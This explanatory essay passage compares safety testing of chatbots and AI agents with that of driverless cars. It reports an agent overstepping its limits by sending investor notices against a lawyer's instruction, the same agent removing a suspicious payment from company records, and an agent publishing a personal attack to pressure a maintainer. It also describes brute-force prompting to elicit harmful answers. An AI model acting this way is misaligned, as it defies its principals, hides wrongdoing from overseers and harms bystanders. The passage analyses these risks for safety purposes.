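Hostile users are the biggest difference between testing language models and testing cars. A chatbot user can run a simple program that sends thousands of prompts in search of one that gets a harmful answer, whereas pedestrians don't cross the road thousands of times to find a movement that a car will misread. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who sends it 30,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to the risk from such a person.

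Language models are easier to test than cars. Jones and colleagues could generate 1.9 million prompts for a single study, whereas a car has to drive for a long time to encounter a few unusual pedestrians. People also usually have time to notice a chatbot's error before acting on it. Driverless cars, however, benefit from a limited operational design domain and a minimal risk condition that makes sense in most places.

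Agents remove some of the protections that Shladover's contrast depends on. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would receive when the company closed. The agent sent notices to all 11 investors, even though a lawyer's note in the files said not to send any until she had approved the figure. It later removed a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder from the company's records. A chatbot would only have drafted the notices, and a person would have had to send them.

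Like cars, agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into reversing the decision.

Agents are still easier to stop safely than cars. A developer can require human approval before an agent deletes a database or makes a payment, and most such tasks can wait a few minutes. But the person who approves these actions has the same kind of job that Uber gave Vasquez, with the same risk of automation complacency after hundreds of harmless requests.
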